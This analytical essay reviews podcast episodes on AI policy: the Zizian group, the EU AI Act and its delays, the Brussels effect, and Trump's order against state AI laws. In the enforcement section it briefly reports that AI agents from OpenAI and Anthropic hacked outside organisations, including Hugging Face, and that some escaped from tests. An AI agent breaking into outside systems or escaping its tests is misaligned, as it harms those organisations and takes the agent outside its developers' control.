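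The Zizians are followers of a blogger known as Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco area hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. Ziz came out of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning that formed largely around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Investigators have linked the group to the deaths of six people between 2022 and 2025: a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's associates. None of the victims worked in AI. The group had broken with the rationalists years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others at a masked protest outside a rationalist gathering in California.

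Vox names the Zizians in the title, puts "death cult" in quotation marks and describes the members as Silicon Valley computer scientists, so the description does not blame people who worry about AI in general. It also recommended *Good Robot*, where listeners could hear from some of those people directly. Read was less careful to separate the group from the wider movement in his newsletter, where he had covered it under the headline "The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults". The plural has some basis, since other small groups around the movement have become controlling and harmed their members, but few of those have killed anyone.

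The attack on Altman's home is a harder case because the attacker wrote about the fear of extinction in his note. Even so, the attack does not follow from the argument. Yudkowsky, who has called for governments to shut down advanced AI by force if necessary, has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals, partly because it would not stop anyone from building the technology.

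## Episodes on AI regulation in Europe and the United States

Governments have so far chosen milder measures than the shutdown Yudkowsky wants. In December 2023, negotiators for the European Union (EU) agreed on the AI Act, which sets duties for companies based on how risky their systems are. Ten days later, Rameswaram covered the deal in the Today, Explained episode *EU vs. AI*. He said there had been "just about zero rules" for AI until then. That was roughly true of Europe and the United States, but China had been enforcing rules on generative AI since August.

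### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge explained that most AI systems then had one specific use, which made it fairly easy to sort them by risk. But the same large language model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, so lawmakers could not tell from the model alone which rules should apply. They reworked the draft several times after ChatGPT appeared. Weatherbed named this as one of the main causes of delay, along with arguments over policing and national security.

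The final talks took about 36 hours, including one session of at least 22 hours. Weatherbed compared the tired politicians to students cramming for an exam. The politicians had agreed on principles, but lawyers still had to write the full text, so she could give Rameswaram only an outline.

The Act bans a few uses of AI. High-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, are legal, but companies must check their data and document how the system works. Most other uses carry few or no duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The episode included a clip of a negotiator listing the bans: live facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, social scoring, and emotion recognition for students and workers. Neither the negotiator nor Weatherbed mentioned the exceptions in the episode, although the negotiators had announced some of them with the deal. For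 example, police may still use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had lobbied against an early plan to treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk, and said they could regulate themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 because they wanted their own AI companies to have room to grow. The three governments proposed compulsory codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Weatherbed joked that they had asked the EU not to regulate general AI at all, which slightly understated their proposal.

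### The timetable

Weatherbed expected the law to take effect in stages and to reach full force after about two and a half years. The table compares her dates with the current ones.

| Part of the law | Weatherbed in December 2023 | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Six months after the law takes effect | 2 February 2025, six months after |
| General-purpose models | Twelve months after, in 2025 | 2 August 2025, but with no fines for the first year |
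| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | By 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | By 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules | By 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

She was right about the first three rows. The last two changed because the EU amended the Act in summer 2026 through the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the technical standards that companies needed were late, and the Commission wanted to reduce paperwork to help European business compete. The full law will take effect more than four and a half years after the episode, and the delayed part includes the high-risk rules at the centre of the original 2021 plan.

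Rameswaram asked whether AI would pose different problems by the time the rules applied. Weatherbed replied that the tiers should be able to absorb new inventions, but that this had also been the plan in 2021, "and look what happened". Her doubt was justified in May 2026, when the Commission concluded that the bans might not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In January, the Commission had already opened an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok, but it had to use a different law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus added the missing ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

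### The Brussels effect

Rameswaram's second guest was Anu Bradford of Columbia University, who wrote *The Brussels Effect*. She explained that few global companies can afford to leave the EU because it has so many well-off consumers, so they follow its rules there. They then often sell the European version of their products everywhere, because making a separate one for other countries would cost more.

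Bradford's simplest example is phone chargers. The EU required a common charging port to reduce waste and spare people from buying several cables. Apple could have kept its own port on iPhones sold elsewhere, but it would have needed two production lines, so it changed the port worldwide. She said cost is the usual reason companies offer one version everywhere, but some products also work badly in several versions. If Facebook applied different speech rules in Europe and the United States, two friends on opposite sides of the Atlantic might each see only part of their conversation.

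Companies can often vary software by country more easily than a charging port. In 2024 Meta held back some of its models from the EU, and Apple delayed its new AI features there. Both blamed European regulation, though Apple's complaint was about competition law. European rules should have a stronger effect abroad when they cover how a company trains and tests a model. If OpenAI satisfies the Commission by testing a model for dangerous abilities, Americans who use the same model benefit too.

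The evidence that the EU has changed companies' behavior is mixed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Several signatories already had safety policies, so their signatures don't prove that the EU changed what they do.

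Bradford also hoped that governments would use the AI Act as a template. South Korea has come closest, with a law in force since January 2026 that puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 but had repealed it by July 2026, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). A Canadian bill died in January 2025 without a vote on its final form. Bradford's "global momentum" has been weak, and the US federal government moved in the opposite direction.

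### Why Europe moved before Congress

Bradford told Rameswaram that Europe leads because its lawmakers are less polarised than the US Congress, technology companies have less influence over them, and civil society groups can argue the other side. She traced the gap to the early 1990s, when the United States decided to leave the internet largely to the market. At the time, the EU was writing common rules so that goods could move freely between its members, and it became the world's regulator partly by accident.

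Rameswaram replied, "So basically what you're saying is, in Europe, you all have functional government," and Bradford agreed. The joke is fair as a comment on Congress, which had passed no broad law on AI. But Weatherbed had just described the same companies lobbying hard in Brussels, with support from three large governments for part of that fight. The EU also needed only about nine months to pass the Omnibus, the Commission's proposal for delays and lighter duties, so a legislature that can act quickly may loosen rules quickly too. The episode compared the EU only with Congress and left out American states, which were already writing AI laws.

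Near the end, Rameswaram asked whether Europe had "met its match" in AI. Bradford conceded that regulating such a fast-moving technology was extremely difficult and that the rules might need revision. But she thought waiting would be worse, because people would be harmed in the meantime, and that companies pursuing profit could not be trusted to protect democracy or individual rights. Her argument supports regulating even if the rules fit the technology poorly, but it does not establish whether companies would still spread Europe's rules around the world.

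Neither guest described the fight that the title "EU vs. AI" suggests, and Bradford said the goal was not to crush the technology. Both guests favoured regulation, though Weatherbed was more doubtful about this law. The opposing case came only in Weatherbed's summary and a few short clips, so a listener would not have learned why a small European company might dread the paperwork. The Commission later responded to that worry by extending some simplified requirements to medium-sized firms.

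### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine.

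Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among them. In one example from July 2026, days before the new powers took effect, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

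On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were still more than a year away. The Commission did have the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, but had not yet used it.

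The first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act involved OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into cases in which the two companies' agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some of these agents had escaped from tests. But a duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it began only at release.

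*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

The Commission has few people for this work. Soares reported that its AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Bradford's theory depends on companies being unable to leave the European market, but in the episode she did not discuss what happens when their home government threatens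 to retaliate on their behalf.

### "AI: 1 — Humanity: 0"

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. King covered it six days later in "AI: 1 — Humanity: 0". Vox's description of the episode names no guest, but one was almost certainly Nitasha Tiku, who covers technology culture for *The Washington Post*. *What does Trump’s AI czar want?*, a Today, Explained article about the order published that month, includes King's interview with her. Avishay Artsy, one of the episode's two producers, wrote the article.

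The published extract is mostly about David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks made his name at the payments company PayPal alongside Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and later founded an investment firm with large stakes in Musk's SpaceX and xAI. In June 2024 he held a fundraising dinner for Trump at his house in San Francisco, which Tiku thought sealed their alliance. She said Sacks was instrumental in the order and worked behind the scenes to win over populist Republicans, assuring them that states could still protect children.

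This is a good account of who wanted the order and why, but it explains little about how the order works. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains these main instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
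- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving customers.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

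None of this cancels a state law. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains that a president cannot override state laws on his own and that only Congress can, by passing a federal law. Overriding state law this way is called preemption. Until Congress acts, the task force has to persuade judges, case by case, that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. One of its suggested arguments is that state laws interfere with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

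Many news outlets missed this. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) attacked headlines saying that Trump had "blocked" state laws. Vox's description was more careful, saying that the order "makes it harder for states to regulate AI". In the interview, King was less precise, saying that the order tells states "you don't get to make laws around AI".

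The order exempts child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI from the bill that advisers were to write for Congress, but it does not place the same limit on the task force. Sacks's promise to worried Republicans about children therefore applied only to a future law, while the lawsuits and grant conditions could begin at once.

### One rule or fifty

The administration mainly argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China and hurt start-ups most, because they have few lawyers. It counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*. That figure exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law, but differing state rules are a real problem. The EU wrote common rules in the 1990s for a similar reason.

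The order also criticizes some states for regulating beyond their borders. This is the Brussels effect within the United States, and it can give California voters some power over products in Texas. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California has enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a national rule to replace them. The EU removed differences between its members by passing common laws, whereas Trump's order targeted state laws first and asked Congress for a standard later. *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this objection in its title and reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the policy a "con". States can also respond faster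 to new harms. Tiku mentioned parents alarmed by reports that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

Trump's own party was divided. Populist Republicans tried and failed to change the order at the last minute, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Steve Bannon, a leading figure on the populist right, warned that "the tech bros are out of control", according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. Some technology lobbyists, by contrast, feared that Sacks had ruined the chance of a national law by acting without Congress.

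Vox presents the order as a defeat for humanity in the episode's title, and writes in the description that it gives "a powerful industry even more power". Calling it a defeat was premature, because every state law was still in force.

### What became of the order

Congress has been slow to provide the national standard. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This was closer to the European approach than anything in Trump's order, which contains no safety duties for developers. In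 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general was still urging Congress to set up a comprehensive system, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

xAI sued to overturn Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI. Few people would call such a law a threat to innovation, and lawmakers in Brussels had just agreed to ban much the same thing. The filing also shows that Sacks's assurances did little to restrain the government's lawyers. Sacks had left his post by July, though he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

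States can also act against AI companies without AI-specific laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. They are relying on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. The order is aimed at AI laws, so a judge would have little reason to throw out a decades-old consumer law just because the defendant makes chatbots.

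Tiku had told King that the industry would probably still win. She expected politicians to agree to some protections for children but avoid measures that would limit the industry's growth, and she advised listeners to watch for the difference. The lawsuits against OpenAI fit her prediction about children. Her prediction about growth, which includes the building of data centres, looks less certain since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises, voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had helped them.

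*Today, Explained* returned to the subject that month with "AI also lost the election", about the newly elected Democrats and the technology companies. The title again presents AI as a contestant, this time a losing one. But Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and many Democrats would have to decide whether a strong federal law is worth giving up existing state laws.
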